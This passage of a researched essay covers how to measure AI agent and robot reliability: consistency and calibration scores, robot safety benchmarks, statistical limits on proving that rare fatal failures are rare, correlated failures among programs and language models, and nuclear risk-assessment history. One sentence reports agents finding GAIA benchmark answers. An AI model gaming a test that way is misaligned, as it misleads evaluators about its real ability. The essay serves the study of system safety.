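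One of the consistency measures, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Suppose one agent succeeds in four out of five runs of every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has an outcome consistency of 0.36 and the second has 1. The second agent is easier to use safely, because its operators can find out which tasks not to give it.

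To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)<sup>2</sup>, where c is the confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For an agent that is 90% confident, (c − y)<sup>2</sup> is 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The Princeton team's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the scores of all 15 agents, four of which appear below.

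| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety (kept separate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The most accurate agent is 63 percentage points more accurate than the least accurate one, but its reliability score is only 0.16 higher. Over the two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. But the accuracy and reliability scales aren't directly comparable, and an agent can score well on consistency by failing every time. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for an agent three times as accurate. An agent whose accuracy rises from 50% to 80% makes fewer than half as many errors, which is a real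 gain even if its reliability score stays the same.

The predictability scores are worse than they look. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time and always gave its confidence as 80% would score 0.84, but the most accurate agent scored 0.81. When one of that agent's successes was compared with one of its failures, its confidence was higher for the success only 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. People could not trust a robot with this weakness to ask for help when it needed it, and a human supervisor would have little idea when to pay attention.

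Most agents handled broken tools well, but rewording the instructions reduced one agent's accuracy by about a quarter. The agents also tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. That may be harmless when an agent is looking up facts, but in a factory, reaching inside a machine before cutting its power can be fatal.

The dashboard's figures also show why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average. The agent with the second-highest reliability broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 out of 1. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of these two numbers, or about 0.97. Including that score would have raised the agent's overall reliability from 0.86 to 0.89 despite these violations. The violations were mostly financial errors, such as wrong refunds, and another language model judged them, so even a perfect score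 would not show that an agent could safely control a machine.

The result held up after the team added newer models, corrected its consistency formula and blocked three ways in which agents could find GAIA's answers. The old formula had given a score of zero to every task with mixed results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models from 2026 were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. However, the newest model in the study dates from May 2026, and more capable ones have come out since.

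An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, so some people expect the problem to disappear as accuracy improves. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before their reliability stopped being a concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. They acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising at the same rate, but they expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Two years of data are not enough to test this judgement.

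Even a 99.999% success rate per task would be too low for a robot if every error could kill someone. At 100 tasks a day, the robot would fail about once every three years. Most errors injure nobody, so a robot's safety depends heavily on which errors it makes and what safeguards keep those errors from harming people.

### Easy questions and visual errors

A more recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), includes newer models and much simpler tasks. The test poses 544 questions to 18 models. Most people can answer these questions easily, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

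The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants, their average fell to 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop follows from multiplying probabilities, since even four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 89% of the time. The same kind of arithmetic applies to a robot that has to do easy things correctly all day.

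The researchers built each group of questions from one that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions of similar difficulty. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models have made significant progress on the test in the last six months. Because the test measures consistency differently than Rabanser and colleagues did, we can't tell whether the trend they found has changed, but a gap between one-off and consistent success clearly remains in late 2026.

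Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. This is a problem for robots, which depend on cameras and other sensors to locate people. A model could correctly apply the rule "never swing the arm towards a person" and still cause the robot to hit someone it had mistaken for a coat on a chair. Longer reasoning, which prevented many errors in Sinha and colleagues' running totals, may not help if the model has misread the image.

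But 73% is a share of the errors on this test, not the rate at which a robot would overlook people. Reading the colours of letters in a neon sign is a different skill from detecting a moving person. Many robots also have depth sensors or lidar and can look again from another angle, which is impossible with a still picture.

### Models that make decisions for robots

A robot can avoid every collision and still do something dangerous, such as leaving a bottle of bleach next to a toddler. Researchers call the common sense needed to avoid such mistakes semantic safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests semantic safety with questions based on text and images. Some of the scenarios come from reports of real injuries. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), models label each situation or action as safe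 or unsafe, and their score is the share of labels that match human judgements.

In that test, a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did about as well as Gemini Robotics-ER, a model for robots that Google had trained on similar questions. Google concluded that both had a strong understanding of physical safety. The researchers also wrote "robot constitutions", lists of rules for a model to follow, and found that amending them automatically could bring a model's answers closer to human judgements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which covers a wider range of injuries and adds computer-generated videos and tasks involving physical constraints.

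A single accuracy figure counts refusing a safe request and approving a dangerous one as equal errors. Refusing to hand over a butter knife is annoying, but agreeing to put a metal pan in a microwave can start a fire. If 50 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a model that approved every request would be 95% accurate. To judge the risk, we need to know how often a model approves dangerous requests.

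*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models for discrimination in tasks involving personal distance, facial expressions, rescue and help at home, and also tested whether the models' responses were safe in context. It cites an earlier experiment in which an algorithm for robots identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. If a robot used such an algorithm to decide when to stop, a low average failure rate could hide a much higher risk for some of the people around it.

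These tests score a model's answers, and estimating an injury rate from a score requires several more numbers. Suppose a household robot faces 20 choices a day in which one option is dangerous, and its model chooses safely 99% of the time. It will make a dangerous choice about every five days. A fleet of 100,000 such robots will cause about 7,300 injuries a year if one dangerous choice in 1,000 injures somebody, and about 73 if one in 100,000 does. Experiments like these can estimate only the 99% figure. The other numbers depend on the home, the people in it and the robot's other safeguards.

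Deployed robots can have safeguards that a question-and-answer test leaves out. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes low-level systems, for tasks such as collision avoidance, that operate alongside the model's reasoning about safety. If the model commands an arm movement that would hit someone, collision avoidance may stop it, so a test of the model alone can overstate the danger. Collision avoidance would not prevent harm that involves no collision, such as harm from bleach.

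Tests can also understate the danger. Researchers think up the hazards themselves or take them from records of ordinary injuries, so the tests, like Waymo's simulations of past crashes, may miss accidents that only a machine would cause.

Testing the model and the safeguards separately would not show how often they fail together. If each failed in one in 1,000 dangerous situations, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one in a million. But if both used the same camera, glare on the lens could make them fail at the same moment, and the rate at which both fail could be close to one in 1,000. Engineers can find such shared weaknesses only by examining or testing the complete robot.

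## How much testing it takes to show that fatal failures are rare

When engineers test a complete robot or car for a long time and it kills nobody, they can put an upper limit on its plausible rate of fatal failures. That limit is often far above the rate they hope to prove.

### The 3/N rule

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e<sup>-λN</sup>. The 95% upper confidence limit on λ is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Setting e<sup>-λN</sup> equal to 0.05 gives λN = ln(20), or about 3. Driving N miles without a failure therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N. The same rule applies to hours, operations or robot-years.

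The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/N would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The chance that a system that passed has a rate below 3/N can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

Each failure raises the limit. After one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, after two it becomes 6.3, and after three 7.8.

The lower the death rate a manufacturer wants to demonstrate, the more testing it needs. Industrial robots in the United States killed about 7.7 people per million robot-years between 2013 and 2017. To show that a new household robot is no deadlier per machine, its manufacturer would need about 390,000 robot-years without a death. A test fleet of 10,000 robots would take 39 years to accumulate that much operation.

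Even these figures are too low if failures are correlated. If a fault appears only in severe storms, the relevant count is the number of severe storms the fleet has been through. Ten such storms without a disaster support only the claim that the chance of disaster is below about 26% per storm.

### How many miles driverless cars need

The best-known use of this rule is *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

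It takes far more driving to show that the cars are better than people. For a 20% improvement, the study gives both 5 billion miles and 11 billion miles, and people cite one or the other. The two figures differ in how likely a fleet that really is 20% safer would be to pass the test. Both come from the same formula:

n = λ<sub>1</sub> × ((z<sub>c</sub> + z<sub>p</sub>) / (λ<sub>0</sub> − λ<sub>1</sub>))<sup>2</sup>

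Here n is the number of miles, λ<sub>0</sub> is the human rate and λ<sub>1</sub> is the fleet's true rate. For 95% confidence, z<sub>c</sub> is 1.645. The other term, z<sub>p</sub>, sets the test's power, which is the chance that the fleet passes. A z<sub>p</sub> of 0 gives a 50% chance, and 0.842 gives 80%.

Over 5 billion miles, the expected number of deaths is about 54 at the human rate and about 43 in the safer fleet. The fleet passes only if it has no more than about 43 deaths, so it would fail about half the time by chance. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are 124 and 99, and the fleet passes with up to about 107 deaths, which gives it roughly an 80% chance of passing. The 11 billion figure is more useful because few people would plan a study that a good fleet would fail half the time.

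The number of miles required depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, and even showing that a fleet is half as deadly as human drivers would take well over a billion.

A test of 11 billion miles could not help regulators decide whether to allow the cars in the first place, because about 99 people would die during it. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would need about 54 years to drive that far. American drivers together cover that distance in less than two days, so the evidence would come quickly once driverless cars were widespread.

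### What Waymo's mileage can show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, very close to RAND's minimum for showing that they match human drivers. But that minimum depends on the human death rate, which fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At the 2026 rate, the minimum is 294 million miles.

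Waymo's cars had also been in two fatal crashes by then, which raises the requirement to 617 million miles. But this calculation compares the number of fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars with a national rate based on deaths, and one death can involve several vehicles. The national rate also includes deaths on freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

Data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety match more closely. In the areas the institute studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The last row of the table halves this figure, on the assumption that human drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are in.

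| Benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million |
| US deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 465 million | 617 million |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, robotaxi areas | 2.2 | 136 million | 215 million | 286 million |
| Vehicles that caused fatal crashes (assumed) | 1.1 | 272 million | 430 million | 571 million |

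If we count every fatal crash, Waymo had two and needed 286 million miles, about 15 million more than it had driven. If we count only crashes that the car caused, the records do not establish any, and Waymo was just short of the 272 million miles it needed. That figure assumes that human drivers cause half of their fatal crashes. If they cause 60%, the requirement drops to 226 million miles, which Waymo had exceeded. Measured against the national death rate, Waymo had driven less than half the miles it needed.

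The choice of benchmark can therefore decide the result. It is better to choose it before looking at the record, because otherwise a company could pick whichever test its cars passed. It isn't obvious, for example, whether to include motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Kalra and Paddock include them. Leaving them out would lower the human death rate and increase the test miles that driverless cars need.

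It can also be hard to decide what counts as the car's fault. When Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025, the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. That crash counts toward the car's safety record, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the driving software.

### Rates too low to test

Aviation sets much stricter targets than road traffic. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the system is at least this reliable, testers would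 have to run the copies for about three times that long without any failure.

Engineers usually repair each bug they find, so they might try to plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and extend the line. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> per input to meet the target. According to the fitted line, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs.

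But engineers can repair a bug only after they find it. The 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The method also assumes that a trend seen over three powers of ten continues for eleven more.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the latest change may have made a system much worse, and that a model fitted to earlier failures cannot reflect this until the next failure happens. Such models are useful for planning tests, but they cannot show that the current version is safe.

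Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the ten billion hours of testing would take about 16 months. Cars and robot arms do not qualify, because they process new sensor data many times a second.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a related conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by calculating how likely a system that has not failed is to keep working. Suppose we consider every failure rate equally plausible before testing. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A robot that has worked for a year without a fatal failure would therefore have only a 50% chance of another such year, if we knew nothing else about it. To have a 99.9% chance of another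 such year, it would need to have already worked for 999 years without a fatal failure.

We usually have other evidence, such as how simple the design is or how carefully engineers checked it. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that feasible testing adds little confidence when the target failure rate is extremely low. Anyone who is confident after the test must have been nearly as confident before it, and that earlier confidence needs its own justification.

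### Starting from what is already known

Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. An assessor first describes how plausible each failure rate seems (the prior), then updates that description with the data. If there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, much of which may be guesswork. For example, an assessor might have good grounds for 90% confidence that a car meets its safety goal, but no idea how high its failure rate would be if it didn't.

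Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to specify only the part of the prior they can defend. Of all the priors consistent with that part, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system's safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. In its example, a company aims for a death rate ε that is one hundredth of the human rate p, and an assessor has confidence θ, before any road tests, that the car meets this goal.

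With a clean record, the least favourable prior puts all of the confidence θ on a car that only just meets the goal. It puts the rest on a car that is only just worse than human drivers, because a much worse car would probably have killed someone during the test. After N miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e<sup>−(p − ε)N</sup>)

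An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles to become 95% confident, while one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, which is close to RAND's figure.

A single death drastically raises the requirement, to about 1.6 billion miles for the assessor who started at 90%, according to the paper's formula. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal would now have only one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles, the lowest rate that the researchers considered possible. A death is therefore strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the lowest possible rate were one in 10<sup>12</sup>, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. The method is cautious, but after a death its result depends heavily on the lowest possible rate,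 which few people could estimate.

The 90% also needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that uses no machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify this system by conventional methods and check how often similarly verified systems later proved faulty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that nobody has worked out how to justify a prior strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. Justifying one would be harder still for a household robot whose learned model chooses every action, since there is hardly any history of similar machines.

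### Counting less serious crashes

Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so it takes less time to measure how often they happen. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a post in a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, proposed using crashes as the main measure. Bishop argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags to keep a crash from becoming fatal, and that about a million miles would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than people do. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and just as often.

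Waymo's record shows how much this helps. Its benchmark for crashes with serious or fatal injuries is 0.21 per million miles. About three such crashes in 37 million miles would be enough to show that its cars do better than the benchmark, and they have driven seven times that distance.

However, we can draw conclusions about deaths only if we assume that driverless cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers'. The benchmarks above imply that roughly one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers is fatal, while two of Waymo's three or so serious crashes appear to have been fatal. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's ratio is different, and the one-in-ten ratio is itself uncertain because the two benchmarks cover different areas.

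The fall in serious crashes could plausibly exaggerate the fall in deaths. If software avoids most ordinary crashes, a larger share of the remaining ones would be crashes that even a careful driver could not prevent. In the fatal San Francisco crash, for example, the Waymo was standing still. Software could also cause a new kind of severe crash by failing to brake at all, as Uber's car did in Tempe.

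Near misses are a weaker substitute. Companies testing with a safety driver have often reported disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye object that a company can avoid disengagements by choosing easy roads. They also doubt that near misses predict crashes in rare, difficult cases. Zhao and colleagues add that better software can make safety drivers more trusting and slower to step in. Takeovers would then fall partly because drivers were missing mistakes.

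### Simulation

A simulator can run billions of miles without endangering anyone. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with about 20 million on real roads. If simulated miles were as good evidence of safety as real ones, Waymo would already have been close to RAND's 11 billion.

But a simulator includes only behaviour its designers put into it or it learned from data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of one version of the driving software. A new version then does something odd, once in 100 million situations, that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't model how people react to that behaviour, it won't show the crash, however many miles it runs.

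Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving that none remain. Engineers can replay a real near miss with small changes, or test thousands of versions of a child running into the road. A failure in a realistic simulation is good evidence of a problem, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety, especially if developers have adjusted the software until it passed those tests.

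### Mathematical proof

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, including ones that no test fleet has encountered. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to proof because they wanted self-driving cars to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and showing with 95% confidence that cars meet the target would take about 90 billion miles of driving without causing a death.

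Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a proposed set of rules that expresses the legal duty of care in mathematics. The rules specify, for instance, how far a car must stay behind the one in front. Researchers can prove that a car will never cause a crash if it always follows the rules and perceives the road correctly. Other drivers can still hit it, because no action is absolutely safe for a car surrounded by others.

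The proof covers the car's decisions and assumes that the car perceives the road accurately enough. In Tempe, Uber's system detected a woman but misjudged where she was going, and a planner that followed every rule could still hit someone if given such a prediction. Perception therefore still needs statistical testing.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to show that fatal failures are rare, because the car would have separate sensing systems that could each detect an object. If two such systems each made a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, and their errors were independent, both would make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Most of the reduction in testing time therefore depends on the systems not sharing a weakness.

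A proof also shows only that a system meets its requirements, which may themselves be wrong. Proving that Boeing's MCAS met its faulty requirements would not have prevented either crash. Proof is most convincing for a simple component with a clear task, such as a controller that must never let a robot arm move while a gate is open. Such components can also provide the prior evidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs.

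### Updates and new places

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing must start again if a single line of the planning software changes, because the change could introduce a new fault. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 17 months to drive 294 million miles. If the company released major updates less than 17 months apart, no version would reach the minimum.

Starting from zero is too strict for most updates, since two versions of the same software usually have much in common. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence still counts. They start with the assessor who was 90% confident in the safety goal, and suppose that the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. The number of additional miles the new version needs depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no less safe than the old one.

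| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very demanding goal. More miles with the old version do not always help. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, and the new version could be worse than that and also worse than human drivers.

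The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a fatal crash. Those miles show only that the rate there is below about 35 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human benchmark. Any stronger claim about deaths in Atlanta relies on miles from other cities and assumes that their roads are similar enough to Atlanta's.

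Companies can limit the danger by sending an update to a few cars first, but a small trial catches only glaring faults. Waymo's cars average roughly 1,000 miles a week each, so 100 cars would cover about 100,000 miles in a week. If none had a fatal crash, the true rate could still, by the 3/N rule, be more than a thousand times the human benchmark. Minor crashes and odd behaviour might reveal a problem sooner, but a fault that appears only in rare conditions would probably reach the whole fleet.

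## Estimating accidents that have not happened yet

When a disaster is too rare to measure, analysts estimate its probability from smaller steps that they can test or that have happened before. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, plays a major role in how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors.

### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree maps what could follow a first failure. If a reactor's cooling pipe bursts, for example, the tree branches according to whether the emergency cooling starts, and again according to whether the containment building holds. The frequency of each path is the frequency of the burst multiplied by the chance of each branch along it, given what has already gone wrong.

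A fault tree traces one unwanted event, such as "the emergency cooling does not start", back to its possible causes. Analysts add the probabilities of rare causes if any one of them is enough to produce the event, and multiply probabilities if several things must go wrong together. They continue down to pump failures, valve failures and human mistakes, for which they may have records. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for US ballistic missiles, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021).

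Estimates most easily go wrong when multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose a robot has two channels, each meant to stop its arm when someone comes too close, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million demands. But if a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, the chance of a double failure is about 0.1 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher.

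| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 60% | About 1 in 17,000 |

Adding a third channel hardly helps if the common cause disables that one too. To get near one in 100 million with two channels, engineers would have to limit common-cause failures to about one failure in 10,000.

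### Do separate programs fail separately?

Engineers can make hardware failures nearly independent by giving each channel its own casing and power supply. For software, they have tried having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this approach. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone from one specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests.

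Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if the versions had failed independently, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two of those cases, eight versions failed.

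The programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard. For instance, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once a computer rounds the numbers. Most of the programmers were students with little work experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small program. They concluded that voting may help less than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

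*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Across a million cases, these programs had 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent it.

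Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But the other groups failed about 416 times on average, because at least two of their three programs failed on the same inputs.

Testing may not reveal such a weakness in a very reliable system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers could easily conclude that the versions were independent.

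### Redundant AI perception

In cars and robots, the redundant channels may be neural networks that look for the same people and obstacles. If the channels failed independently, the system would need far less testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100 million demands takes about 300 million demands without a failure. With two independent channels, about 37,000 failure-free demands on each would be enough. Mobileye's proposal to establish safety with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving depends on this kind of reduction in testing.

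Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether this assumption holds for neural networks. They trained networks to classify small images and varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even for the most different networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, where 0 would mean no relationship. If two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands had the same correlation, they would fail together about once in 17,000 demands, so the second channel would prevent only about 40% of the first channel's failures.

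The 0.60 figure comes from simple images and fairly common errors, so it isn't an estimate for a car. Training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the same object reduced the correlation more efficiently, although not enough to match independent channels. This supports combining different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and radar, rather than running two networks on one camera image.

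### Why models from different companies can fail together

Different language models may share causes of failure. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so the same error or gap can end up in many models. Developers also use similar designs and training methods, and companies that sell seemingly different products may use the same supplier's model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models to check each other may therefore get less protection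 than expected.

These figures don't show how often both models are wrong, which is what a fault tree needs. Some wrong answers are also tempting to everyone, including people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 568 questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The evidence that models share errors is strong, but nobody can use it to work out how often two of them would fail together while controlling a machine.

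### The Reactor Safety Study and what happened next

Nuclear power offers the best test of how accurate such estimates are. In the 1950s and 1960s, US officials commonly put the chance of a major reactor accident at about one in a million a year, largely on expert judgement. According to Wellock, the NRC's historian, General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a safety consultant, estimated about one in a thousand, allowing for single causes that could disable several components at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

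The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scale attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents with event trees and fault trees. About 60 people worked on it for three years under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, 50 times the customary estimate of one per million.

Accidents have been more frequent than that estimate. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years, or about one in 6,200. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, so counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives five, or one in 3,700. At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 7%. The record suggests that the estimate was several times too low, but does not prove it.

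The comparison is also a little unfair, since the study covered only American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The study did cover plants like Three Mile Island, which had its accident in 1979. American plants had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then, so by the study's figures the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2%.

Critics attacked the study even before that accident. Its summary claimed that 100 reactors were no more likely than a meteorite to kill 1,000 people, with a chance of one in a million a year. It compared this highly uncertain estimate with risks that have long records, such as air crashes. A later NRC history concedes that the summary expressed more confidence than the limited data justified. Wellock also lists incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review as problems. The NRC partly rejected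 the study in 1979.

The accident at Three Mile Island restored much of the study's reputation. The study had found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the dramatic ruptures that had preoccupied designers, and the accident began with minor faults of this kind. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues partly defend the method using data on warning events at mostly Western reactors. They find major improvements since 1979 and a recent rate of core damage similar to what plants now calculate, but they consider the method weak at giving an absolute figure for overall risk.

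This history suggests that fault trees are better for finding a plant's weak points than for estimating how often it will melt down. In a later study of five plants, the NRC advised caution about any calculated frequency below one in 100,000 reactor-years. Analysts of AI should probably be even more cautious, because the 1975 team could draw on over 20 years of reactor safety analysis and on failure records for ordinary parts, while learned models change every few months.

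### From a wrong output to deaths on a power grid

An event tree for an AI system has to start with the system's authority, meaning what it can do without a person's consent. The system may just display information, or it may recommend an action, act unless somebody objects, or act alone. In 2003, the Ohio utility's software could raise alarms but could not cut off customers, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode could fire.

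Analysts therefore learn little about the danger from knowing only that a grid, a nuclear plant, an air traffic centre or an army uses AI, because the danger depends largely on what the AI can control. A model that can move a reactor's control rods could cause an accident more directly than one that searches its maintenance manuals. The same is true of a model that clears aircraft to land compared with one that predicts delays, and of one that selects and fires on targets compared with one that sorts surveillance images. To estimate today's risk, analysts would need a list from each operator or regulator of what the AI systems are permitted to do.

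A hypothetical electric utility uses a learned model to recommend which power lines to switch off, and an operator must approve each recommendation. On a hot afternoon, a faulty sensor leads the model to recommend switching off a line that the network needs. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Chance | Where a real figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous advice on a day of heavy demand | Once a year | Measured by running the model without acting on it |
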